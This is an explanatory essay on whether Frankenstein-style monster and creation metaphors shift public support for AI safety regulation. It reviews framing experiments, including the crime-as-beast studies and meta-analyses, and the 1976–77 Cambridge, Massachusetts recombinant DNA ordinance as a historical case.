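# How Monster and Creation Metaphors Affect Public Support for AI Safety Regulation

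## What monster and creation metaphors are, and how they could change opinion

Monster and creation metaphors describe a new technology through old stories about makers and what they made. Monster framing presents the technology as a dangerous creature that escapes or turns on its makers. Creation framing presents it as the making of life or mind, often with the charge that the makers are playing God. Critics used these metaphors for gene splicing in the 1970s and later for modified crops and cloning, and writers now use them for artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026, Patricca (2026) wrote in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, a Chicago newspaper article, "We are Victor now", meaning Victor Frankenstein. Eleven days later, Luzzi (2026) argued in *AI's Frankenstein Moment* that Mary Shelley's novel can help people understand and deal with AI.

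AI safety rules are laws that require developers to test, restrict or stop systems that could do serious harm. Calling AI a monster, or describing its development as an act of creation, could raise or lower support for such rules. There is no reason to expect every metaphor to have the same effect, because the stories differ in who is at fault, and different faults call for different remedies.

### The stock stories

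A golem, in Jewish legend, is a figure of earth or clay that a person brings to life with incantations and Hebrew letters. Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* describes it as a helper, or the rescuer of a community in danger, which in many tellings runs amok and threatens its creator. The most famous version concerns Rabbi Löw of sixteenth-century Prague. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss*, he animates the figure by putting a slip of paper with God's name in its mouth, and removes the slip every Friday evening for the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and trouble follows. His mistake was carelessness in running the golem, not the decision to build it, so the remedy is an off switch and someone responsible for using it.

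Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), retold Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). A lazy apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the words that stop it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Training and supervision would have saved him, because he used a power he had only half learned. Wiener took a further point from W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as a payment for their son's death. Magic, he wrote, grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to be just as literal. This account has no monster, and the harm comes from a bad order rather than from malice in the machine. Of all the stock stories, it is probably the closest to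 what AI safety researchers worry about.

In Greek myth, Pandora opens a container and lets out the world's evils. They could only have been stopped before she opened it, so the story works well for people who want to prevent something but poorly for people who want to manage something that already exists.

"Playing God" is more an accusation than a story. According to *Synthetic Life and the Value of Life*, people who use the phrase usually mean either that scientists have the skill to do something but not the wisdom to do it safely, or that they have crossed a line nobody should cross. The first objection is a reason for caution and testing, and more wisdom would resolve it, but no safety test could resolve the second.

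### Two readings of *Frankenstein*

Victor Frankenstein, a student, assembles a human-like body, gives it life and runs away at the sight of it. The creature means well at first, but it turns to violence after people recoil from its looks, and it kills Victor's brother, best friend and bride.

In the traditional reading of *Frankenstein*, Victor's crime was making the creature at all. Shelley's introduction to the 1831 edition gives this reading good support. She called her student's work "unhallowed arts" and thought any human attempt to mock the Creator's mechanism "supremely frightful". A reader who applies this reading to a technology concludes that it should be banned, because no care taken afterwards can undo the offence of creating it.

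On the abandonment reading, Victor's crime is running away from the creature just after bringing it to life. In *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, the creature tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Victor then feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were". The philosopher Van den Belt (2017) credits the political theorist Langdon Winner with first applying this reading to technology, in 1977. Winner argued that developers owe their inventions continued attention after release. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould and the sociologist Bruno Latour later read the novel similarly. A reader who agrees with them will want makers to have duties such as monitoring, repair and liability.

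Gould denied that hubris is a theme of the book. Van den Belt finds this astonishing, given what Shelley wrote in 1831, and he is right, because the novel contains both hubris and neglect. His more important objection is political. If neglect is the only thing that can go wrong, the public may discuss how to look after new creations but never whether to make them. Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* illustrates this by presenting Latour's advice to love technologies like children as a reason to rethink the precautionary principle, the rule of holding back when harm is possible and knowledge is poor. It names modified crops and nuclear power among the technologies at stake. The abandonment reading can therefore help both a legislator drafting a liability law and a company that wants to keep building and promises to take care of what it makes. Patricca opens with the same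 reading under a headline in favor of reining in AI.

One episode fits neither reading neatly. The creature asks for a mate, and Victor starts to make her but destroys her unfinished, because their children might make "the very existence of the species of man a condition precarious". Van den Belt compares this to an appeal to the precautionary principle. Today it would be called an argument from existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent disaster. Victor responds by refusing to take the next step while the first creature is still at large. The New Atlantis is more critical, arguing that Victor once more prefers a grand abstraction to the person in front of him. Still, the episode is the novel's closest precedent for a moratorium (a temporary halt to an activity, by law or agreement).

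### Metaphors and frames

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, so that people apply what they know about the familiar thing to the unfamiliar one. A frame is a broader concept, a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects stand out and suggests what the problem is and what should be done. Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, treats metaphors as one of several devices, along with catchphrases and pictures, that instantly call up a whole frame.

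The same few frames recur across scientific controversies. Nisbet and Scheufele's *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues* lists social progress, economic development, morality, scientific uncertainty, public accountability, a third way between two camps, and Pandora's box, also called Frankenstein's monster or runaway science. Nisbet also describes a conflict frame, favoured by political reporters, about who is winning. Monster framing belongs to the Pandora's box frame. Creation framing belongs mostly under morality, which in this list covers respecting or crossing limits. Someone can fear a runaway machine without thinking it blasphemous, or object on religious grounds to a clone that threatens nobody.

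Nisbet warns against confusing a frame with a policy position, since any frame can include arguments for or against a policy, or neutral ones. Nisbet and Scheufele, for example, define the Pandora's box frame as a call for precaution and also as fatalism: "action is futile, path is chosen, no turning back". The same image of an escaped monster can therefore lead some people to demand a law and others to conclude that it is too late for one.

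### From words to opinion

Monster metaphors could most obviously change opinion by frightening people. A monster is a threat, and people who feel threatened may want the state to protect them. Whether they do seems to depend on what else they hear. Nisbet expects frightening appeals to make people fatalistic when nobody tells them what can be done.

Disgust works differently because it is directed at something specific. In a 1997 essay, the bioethicist Leon Kass defended the horror most people feel at human cloning as a kind of wisdom. The New Atlantis points out that Kass meant horror at the act of cloning, not at the clones. Victor Frankenstein does the opposite, feeling no revulsion while he works and then directing all of it at the creature. Disgust is probably a weaker force against software than against modified food or cloned babies, because software doesn't involve eating or childbirth.

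A metaphor might also change minds with hardly any emotion, through what it leads people to infer about AI. Someone who pictures AI as a creature might infer that it has wants of its own and should be caged, while someone who pictures an enchanted broom might infer that we should learn the words that stop it. Nisbet adds that a frame works only where it fits what the audience already believes. Campaigners who likened the distortion of climate science to the case for invading Iraq, for example, energized liberals but left many other Americans indifferent or hostile.

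Creation framing can distinctively affect opinion by appealing to moral rules that allow no trade-offs. Someone who believes that only God should create life or mind will not make an exception even for a cure for cancer. Such people may be a ban's firmest supporters. They may also be reluctant to support a licensing scheme, since a licence permits the forbidden act under certain conditions.

The last way these metaphors could change opinion is through the news media. Vivid language attracts coverage, which brings an issue to the attention of voters and legislators, whatever they end up thinking of it. The trailer for *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film on climate change, called it "the most terrifying film you will ever see", and a *Time* cover that year told readers to be very worried. Nisbet believes the publicity triggered the coverage, though he does not test this.

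### Four outcomes that people confuse

"Public opinion" can mean at least four things here, and a metaphor might move one of them and leave the rest alone.

Disliking a technology is different from supporting its regulation, which means agreeing that government should set rules for it. Many people who enjoy driving want speed limits, and someone who hates AI may still oppose regulating it because they trust the government even less. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, whatever their opinion on it. Willingness to act covers writing to a representative, attending a public meeting, donating, and voting.

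Polls on climate change show that an issue can have low salience even when many people are concerned about it. Nisbet cites a December 2008 poll in which 1 percent of Americans named climate change or the environment as the top priority for the coming year, while more than 40 percent named the economy. A month later, 30 percent called climate change "a top priority" when pollsters asked about it directly, but it still ranked last among 20 problems. He adds that how strongly people hold their opinions is a central influence on whether they write letters, march or join groups. Legislators have little reason to hurry a rule that many people mildly support but nobody writes to them about.

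### How the talk could backfire

Backfire here means any outcome that hurts the case for workable rules. The most obvious is that people support rules less after hearing the message. Others are fatalism, ridicule, polarisation along party lines, and blame directed at the wrong people or organisations.

Nisbet saw several of these in the reception of Gore's film, whose publicity, he wrote, turned climate change into an environmental Frankenstein's monster. Forecasts of particular disasters were much less certain than the basic link between human activity and warming, so opponents could cast doubt on that link by attacking the forecasts as "alarmism." Because Gore was a Democratic politician, the mockery also reminded people of their party loyalties. FrameWorks Institute's *Climate Change and Environment*, a guide for campaigners, recommends showing solutions alongside the urgency and avoiding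 crisis language, because such language leaves people overwhelmed and disengaged.

Misplaced blame matters more for AI than it did for climate change. Wiener thought that one attraction of automatic machines was that people could hand responsibility for a disastrous decision to a device nobody fully understands. A headline about a monster also shifts some of the responsibility to the machine, so the company that trained and sold the AI starts to look like a bystander, or even the first victim.

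This list describes what could happen, but the evidence for it is weaker than the confident advice suggests. American conservatives had reasons to resist climate policy before Gore's film. Nisbet spent years recommending gentler frames, such as public health and green jobs, but in 2019, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, he called himself a former advocate of framing who had become a sceptic. He described one study in which talk of health or economic benefits did not change attitudes. The study concluded that campaigners should keep stressing the environmental risks of doing nothing.

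### How to tell whether a metaphor did anything

An experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, shows how researchers test such claims. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a neutral definition of AI. One group then read that AI could improve lives and solve problems. A second read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", a third read both statements, and a control group read only the definition. (The researchers also varied the pictures that people saw.)

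The experiment randomly assigned people to groups that read different things. With several hundred people in each group, the groups will be much alike in age, party, religion and prior fear of robots. If their answers then differ by more than chance would readily produce, the sentence they read caused the difference, which researchers call a framing effect. The control group shows what people think without that framing.

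On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one and 2.50 in the control group. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was unlikely to be due to chance. Neither group differed reliably from the control group, so the study does not show that the threat of human extinction lowered support compared with saying nothing.

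Effect size, written *d*, puts such gaps on a common scale by dividing the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small. Bingaman and colleagues report 0.17 for the hopeful sentence compared with the frightening one (their rounded averages give a figure nearer 0.2, which is also small). If one person were picked at random from each of those two groups, the reader of the hopeful sentence would be the more favourable about 55 times in 100.

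Bingaman and colleagues averaged answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether. They did not ask about licences, testing or liability, so their result combines attitudes to the technology with views on a ban, and shows almost nothing about support for regulation. Participants also read only one sentence, once, and answered the questions straight afterwards. Repetition might make the effect larger, but ordinary political argument might shrink it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the political scientist James Druckman objects that most framing studies leave out the competing messages people hear in real life.

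Historical cases involve real laws and years of argument, but unlike in an experiment, nobody assigned the metaphors at random. Suppose a parliament bans a technology a year after newspapers start calling it a Frankenstein science. The phrase may have alarmed voters, who then pressed their representatives. An accident may have led to both the phrase and the ban. Or opponents who already had the votes may have adopted the phrase because it was useful. The newspaper coverage would look the same in all three cases, and we can't observe what parliament would have done without the phrase.

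Historians can still rule out some explanations. If a law was already being drafted before the metaphor appeared, it did not begin with the metaphor. If the same word was common in the press of two countries and only one of them legislated, the word was not enough by itself to produce a law. Minutes, letters and early drafts can narrow the explanations further, since they record what legislators had in front of them when they decided.

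## The experiments that described crime as a beast

The best-known experiments on a monster metaphor are about crime, not technology. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on a fictional city called Addison. Half read that "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and that it was "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that crime was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The rest of the report was the same for everyone, with reported crimes rising in three years from 46,177 to more than 55,000, and murders from 330 to more than 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do to reduce crime.

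The researchers had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. If readers apply this knowledge to crime, the beast should make them think of police and prisons, and the virus of social reform.

Two coders sorted the students' answers without knowing which version each student had read. More police, harsher sentences and new jails counted as enforcement, while better schools, a stronger economy and a search for root causes counted as reform. A mixed answer went to whichever side had more suggestions, or counted half for each if the numbers were equal. The coders dropped the 6 percent of answers that suggested nothing. Among the rest, 74 percent of the beast group and 56 percent of the virus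 group favoured enforcement. The students also underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 15 underlined the metaphor, and the vast majority underlined the statistics.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four more experiments online. In one, with 253 Americans, the two versions differed by a single word ("Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", or a virus), and the gap was almost as large, at 71 percent for beast and 54 percent for virus. In another, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. Which word they had seen made no difference, so the word apparently has to describe crime to have an effect. When the metaphor opened the report, 40 percent of beast readers and 22 percent of virus readers wanted to look further into the police or prisons, but the effect disappeared when the same sentence came last.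 Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read after it. For example, the phrase "defense systems have weakened" suggests something different about an animal attack than about an infection.

They also reported that the metaphor divided people more than party did, but their later data suggest the opposite. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), 939 people picked the best measure from a list. Enforcement was the first choice of 42 percent of those who read that crime was a beast and 31 percent of those who read that it was a virus. The gap between Republicans and everyone else was twice as large, at 55 percent to about a third. The metaphor moved Democrats and independents by 12 or 13 points and Republicans hardly at all, perhaps because Republicans already had firm views on crime.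 People who had forgotten the metaphor by the end were as affected as those who remembered it.

### The missing plain version

None of these experiments directly compared the beast with a plain description of crime, so they can't show how much each metaphor contributed to the 18-point gap among the students. If 56 percent of students would have favoured enforcement after reading a plain report, the beast caused the whole gap by raising support. If 74 percent would have, the virus caused it by lowering support. If 80 percent would have, both metaphors lowered support, the beast by less. The difference matters to campaigners because someone who decides against calling a thing a beast will usually describe it plainly, not call it a virus.

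The synonym experiment comes closest to providing a comparison group without a metaphor, since its crime report used neither one. About 64 percent of its readers favoured enforcement, 7 points below the beast group and 10 points above the virus group in the one-word experiment. But these were separate samples, and chance could easily produce a 7-point difference between groups of that size.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) included a control text that opened with the literal sentence "Crime is a problem". They also suspected that other phrases in the crime report, such as "in good shape" and "succumbed to", extended the metaphor, so they wrote versions without them. Participants ranked five measures: street patrols, longer prison sentences, school reform, jobs and welfare, and neighbourhood watch. Each participant's score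 was the number of enforcement measures among their top two choices.

Steen and colleagues ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The first three had only about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, so they made the fourth larger and analysed 1,026 people. The average score in the fourth experiment was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the plain version. Removing the supporting phrases made no difference either.

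Simply reading about crime did seem to matter. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans, whichever version they read. The facts in the report may therefore have had the effect expected of the beast metaphor. However, the earlier question was about the country's ten top cities and the later one was about Addison, a city with soaring crime, so people could want more police there without having changed their minds.

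### The argument over neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five measures had been misclassified. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement because people in an earlier survey had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but people in a 2014 survey rated it 37. Once Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform, beast readers were about 5 points more likely than virus readers to choose enforcement, both in Steen and colleagues' large experiment and in a new one of their own. Under the old classification, virus readers were more likely to choose enforcement in the combined data, so the result is fragile.

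Their better evidence comes from another new experiment, which left out neighbourhood watch and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of those who read that crime was a beast and 53.4 percent of those who read that it was a virus. If the metaphor had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The gap was 18 points in the first experiment, 11 in the 2013 experiments and less than 8 here. Some of that difference may be due to format, because the students in the first experiment wrote their own answers and later participants chose from lists, but I still would not base a campaign on the 18-point gap.

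Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the original student experiment with 115 people and reported that they had replicated its result. However, the beast group's greater support for enforcement was statistically significant only after they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed both approaches equally. They also used a test that looked for a difference only in the expected direction, and they did not include a version of the text without a metaphor.

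Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to the plain version, "Crime is a problem." People rated it at 58 out of 100 for how severe it made crime seem, compared with 80 for the beast, so the two sentences differ in more than metaphor. That objection is right, but it does not justify comparing two metaphors instead. A campaigner needs to know whether the beast works better than the words they would otherwise use, and those words need not be perfectly neutral. In the same survey, "Crime is a horrific problem" scored 81 for severity and seemed far less metaphorical than the beast, which suggests it would be a better control. Comparing it with the beast would show whether the metaphor has any effect beyond making crime seem severe, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky did not run that experiment.

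### Averages over many experiments

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined the results of 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants in total, in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies. It included only experiments that had a non-metaphorical version, so it excluded the 2011 beast study but included all four experiments by Steen and colleagues. The average effect size was 0.11, about half of what researchers usually call small.

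In experiments that changed only the wording, the average effect was 0.04. Metaphorical words had a larger effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is (0.27), than on attitudes, which include policy preferences (0.03). Brugman and colleagues found no reliable effect on what people intended to do. A monster metaphor could therefore make a technology seem more dangerous while barely changing people's views on regulating it.

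The average effect was higher, at 0.22, for messages built around a metaphorical idea, even when the individual words were literal. For example, news coverage can treat an election as a race by reporting who is ahead. Such coverage also gives readers different information than an article about the candidates' policies would, so the effect cannot be due to the metaphor alone. On science and education topics, the effect of these messages was only 0.11.

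Even these averages may be slightly high. The average effect was 0.13 for experiments published in journals and 0.05 for those in dissertations, conference papers and books. That difference might be due to chance, but it could also arise if journals are more likely to publish positive results.

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), an older meta-analysis, is more encouraging to campaigners. It found an average correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.14. The correlation rose to 0.42, a large effect, when a message used a single fresh metaphor early on and its subject was familiar. "Crime is a beast" had no detectable effect in Steen and colleagues' stripped-down version, even though it comes close to meeting all of these conditions. It appeared once, in the first sentence, and people in the 2014 survey rated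 it as a fairly unusual way to describe crime. The 0.42 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a campaigner should expect.

Perhaps fresh metaphors help indirectly. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, wrote an opinion article calling for United Nations troops to intervene between two fictional countries. In different versions, the region risked being "trapped" in war (a familiar metaphor), "entangled" in it (a fresher one) or "involved" in it (plain language). In the first of three experiments, with 331 Americans, agreement with sending troops averaged 5.65 out of 7 for the familiar metaphors and 5.36 for the fresh ones, which was only slightly above the 5.27 for plain language.

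Ahrens and colleagues did find that readers liked the text more when it used fresh metaphors, and that readers who liked it more also viewed the policy more favourably. In two further experiments with a shorter article, fresh metaphors were linked to views of the policy indirectly, through how novel and enjoyable readers found the language. These links are weaker evidence than a direct difference between groups, because the researchers randomly assigned the wording but not how much people liked the article. Someone who already favours intervention may well enjoy an article that argues for it.

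Other experiments found no advantage for metaphor. Nerlich (2017), who studies metaphors and had expected them to matter, discusses two of these experiments in *Do metaphors really matter?* In one, Weisberg and colleagues described heritable changes to human genes as editing, engineering, hacking or surgery. The choice of word generally did not affect Americans' attitudes, and neither did stressing the risks. Support was already high, which may have left little room for the words to raise it.

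The other study, by van der Linden and colleagues, tested ways of telling people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Every version raised people's estimates of the agreement, but plain text and a pie chart raised them more than the metaphors did. This is a hard test for metaphor because a percentage is already easy to understand, but it is realistic because campaigners often have a simple fact available.

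A metaphor can also backfire. Ahrens and colleagues cite research by Hauser and Schwarz that linked describing illness as a war to more fatalistic beliefs.

### What one monster metaphor can do

A single monster word would probably change a policy view by an effect size of roughly 0.03 or 0.04 compared with plain language. If half the public supported a rule, that would raise support to between 51 and 52 percent, assuming the metaphor pushed people towards the rule at all. The gap of nearly 8 points between beast and virus readers in 2015 is best treated as a generous upper limit, because the virus metaphor may have produced part of it. A whole article built around the monster metaphor might move opinion by 4 to 9 points, though some of that change would come from the information in the article.

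Real campaigns may shift opinion more than these experiments did, since they often use stronger metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars analyse in real political language are typically more negative and extreme than those used in experiments.

The Addison experiments measured what kind of remedy people wanted, not whether they wanted the government to act, since police patrols and school reform are both public policies. If the result carries over to technology, calling a machine a monster might make people prefer containment and punishment to other rules without making them more likely to support regulation.

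## Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 to 1977

The crime experiments suggest that a single monster word hardly changes people's views on policy. A politician may still use one to get an issue into the newspapers. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later admitted to doing this during a dispute over gene splicing at Harvard. The dispute ended with the first American law on the technique.

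Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have cut from one organism and joined to DNA from another. They put the combined molecule into a host, often the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it each time it divides.

### The scientists' own alarm

The biologists doing this work were the first to call for restraint. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking colleagues to postpone some of the experiments, while conceding that nobody had demonstrated the potential dangers. The group also called for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*).

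Most of the 155 participants at Asilomar were molecular biologists, according to the historian Leber's *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (2025). Sixteen journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist also attended. The participants decided to end the pause and draw up safety rules. *Rolling Stone* called the meeting "The Pandora's Box Congress". Critics later complained that it had treated the issue as a technical problem and left out ethics and the public.

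The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, published its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They combined physical containment, such as protective clothing and airlocks, with biological containment, which meant using host organisms too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, rated from P1 to P4. The guidelines applied only to research the NIH funded.

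### The mayor's Frankenstein

In the spring of 1976, Harvard was planning to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory with $500,000 from the NIH. The molecular biologist Mark Ptashne had proposed the laboratory, and the biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate, objected. On 8 June, the *Boston Phoenix* put the dispute on its cover under the words "Biohazards at Harvard" and told readers that the research "creates new life forms".

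Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, came from a working-class family and had fought Harvard for years over its tax privileges. He had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. Leber writes that Vellucci learned of the laboratory from the *Phoenix*. The Distillations podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) instead credits Barbara Ackermann, a city councillor, who had heard about the plan at a Harvard meeting the day after watching *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a deadly microbe from space. Vellucci spoke to Hubbard and Wald, then called for a public hearing.

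The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* quotes a press release in which Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned of "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator" and added that a microorganism could be "just as destructive as a full scale monster". Gizmodo quotes him asking, "Is this the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream?" He said in a television documentary that the experiments might produce infections, or "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". On 16 June 1976, one Boston paper ran the headline "City to Probe Harvard Frankenstein-Lab", and another reported that officials feared a laboratory "monster".

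The hearing began on the evening of 23 June, the day the NIH guidelines came out, and lasted until about midnight. Protesters held up a banner reading "No Recombination without Representation". Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning jargon, and demanded a guarantee of zero risk. He said that his Frankenstein remarks, which some people had taken as a joke, were his way of describing what might happen when genes are combined in a new way, and that this was "a deadly serious matter".

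Other speakers made more ordinary arguments. Hubbard said that laboratory workers would carry the bacteria out on their clothes, skin and hair. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), testified that people in MIT's laboratories got sick, and compared the NIH guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Ptashne answered that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. David Clem, a councillor, asked Ptashne what he would do if one did. Clem decided that he could not judge the scientific risk and looked instead at who had written the rules. He objected to people with an interest in the research also regulating it.

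Vellucci wanted to ban all recombinant DNA experiments in the city for two years. At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council instead adopted a three-month "good faith" moratorium on only those experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. The vote was 5 to 4, according to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a left-wing group that opposed the laboratory. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

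In an interview on 9 May 1977, Vellucci said that journalists were "never satisfied unless I gave them that touch of Frankenstein", and so "I played Frankenstein to the high heavens." That month he also wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about a "strange, orange-eyed creature" supposedly seen in New England. Leber takes the letter as a sign that science fiction had caused real fear, at least for a while. Given the interview, the letter could just as well have been another performance.

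### The citizens' board and its ordinance

In July the council also asked for a panel of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to study the risks. Some people wanted it to include supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this, explaining in a City of Cambridge document that the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. According to Science for the People, the board had nine members, none of them a working research scientist, though several worked in public health. The members included a nurse, a social worker, a nun and a philosopher of science, Sheldon Krimsky.

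The board worked rather like a jury, cross-examining experts from both sides at meetings held twice a week for more than four months. By The Harvard Crimson's count, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it reported unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's work in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*.

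The council turned nearly all the recommendations into law on 7 February, by nine votes to none. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Each institution also had to:

- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff;
- include a technician and an outside community representative on its own safety committee;
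- use specially weakened host organisms for any work in a P3 laboratory;
- check whether the organisms it made resisted common antibiotics;
- try to detect whether host organisms were surviving in its workers, for example by monitoring their gut bacteria;
- report any unusual illness among those workers.

A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the facility. The ordinance banned only the experiments that the NIH considered too dangerous for a P3 laboratory using weakened hosts. Vellucci tried one last time to widen the ban, lost, and voted for the ordinance, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported.

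The Economist's *One city's concern* reported a seven-month delay to research at Harvard and MIT. Harvard never used the new rooms for P3 experiments, because the NIH had relaxed its guidelines before the rooms were ready.

In 1981 the council extended its rules to companies that manufactured with recombinant DNA. Vellucci cast the only vote against, saying such work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people. Biogen, one of the companies, had already said it would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. When Biogen opened its Cambridge laboratory, Vellucci cut the ribbon and said he liked recombinant DNA experiments, "particularly when they pay taxes". The city now has more than 250 biotechnology companies. Clem, the councillor who had questioned Ptashne sharply, became a major developer of laboratory buildings.

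Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the country's strictest biosafety ordinance unexpectedly created a good environment for business and kept the industry in the city. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* reports a similar view from the historian Robin Scheffler, who thinks that settled rules gave lenders and property developers the confidence to invest. That is plausible, but companies also had an obvious reason to locate near Harvard and MIT. The evidence that the ordinance did not drive the industry away is much stronger than the evidence that the ordinance attracted it.

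### Did Frankenstein help?

On one reading, Vellucci deserves much of the credit for the sensible rules that followed. His talk of a monster, in this view, led the city to hold a hearing in front of television cameras about an obscure quarrel among biologists that would otherwise have stayed inside Harvard. King did not recall any journalist interviewing him on the subject before the hearings.

The monster metaphor probably publicised the hearing more than it caused it. At the hearing on 23 June, Vellucci said he had been making his Frankenstein references over the past week, but by 16 June newspapers were already reporting that the city would investigate. The "creation" press release announced a hearing he had already called. The *Phoenix* article, the feud with Harvard and the split among scientists had all come first. Vellucci gave the split as his reason for getting involved, telling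 the documentary that "Nobel Prize winners are disagreeing with Nobel Prize winners", which left a layman to decide.

The publicity also mobilised supporters of the research. Berg and James Watson, another Nobel laureate, wrote to Vellucci because they feared a complete ban. Harvard and MIT began a public relations campaign, with street stalls and laboratory tours for city officials.

On the other reading, Cambridge got good rules because the board ignored the monster imagery. The ordinance supports this. Its provisions on antibiotics, gut bacteria and sick workers address the kind of worry that Hubbard and King had raised, and none of its provisions relies on that imagery. The city manager had also kept committed partisans off the board.

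Leber is sceptical of this story too. He draws on Rae Goodell, who studied the dispute at the time and interviewed Vellucci. She noted that the board lacked technical expertise, that Harvard was close to approving the laboratory before the hearings began, and that critics were not organised enough to match the universities' campaign. The board also had the NIH guidelines to start from. A panel without existing guidelines, or one that no university had tried to persuade, might have been less moderate.

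The two readings are compatible, since one is about how the issue reached the public and the other is about how the city settled it. Invoking Frankenstein helped attract reporters, but it failed in July and again in February as an argument for the ban Vellucci wanted. It might have affected the vote on the moratorium, which would have been defeated if one councillor had changed sides. Ackermann later said that *The Andromeda Strain* had fed her doubts about the laboratory, but this does not show that fiction decided a vote.

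It is also hard to know what most residents thought. Accounts of public alarm rely on packed hearings and on letters, including one from a residents' committee that called a nuclear accident "swift and merciful" by comparison. People who stayed at a hearing until midnight are unlikely to be typical. The council's vote went from 5–4 to 9–0, but councillors could have come to agree on a policy without any change in public opinion.

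Cambridge shows that monster talk does not always prevent moderate regulation, and that strict rules do not always drive away an industry. One case can't show how often they do, or whether the city would have passed the same ordinance under a quieter mayor. San Diego, Princeton and Berkeley also had disputes that led to local rules. Comparing what politicians said there would be a better test than another account of Cambridge.

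### The federal law that never came

Leber thinks the Cambridge dispute had its greatest effect in Washington, where Edward Kennedy, a senator from Massachusetts, took up the issue. The case for a federal law was that the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. When Kennedy asked the agency's director whether industry was taking equivalent precautions, the director admitted he did not know. In March 1977 a federal committee recommended national legislation. The Carter administration backed the idea, and Congress considered more than a dozen bills.

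Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill that September. Other versions, each weaker than the last, survived until 1980, but none passed. Lobbying by scientists was a huge factor, according to *Distillations*. Watson, who regretted supporting the original pause, campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

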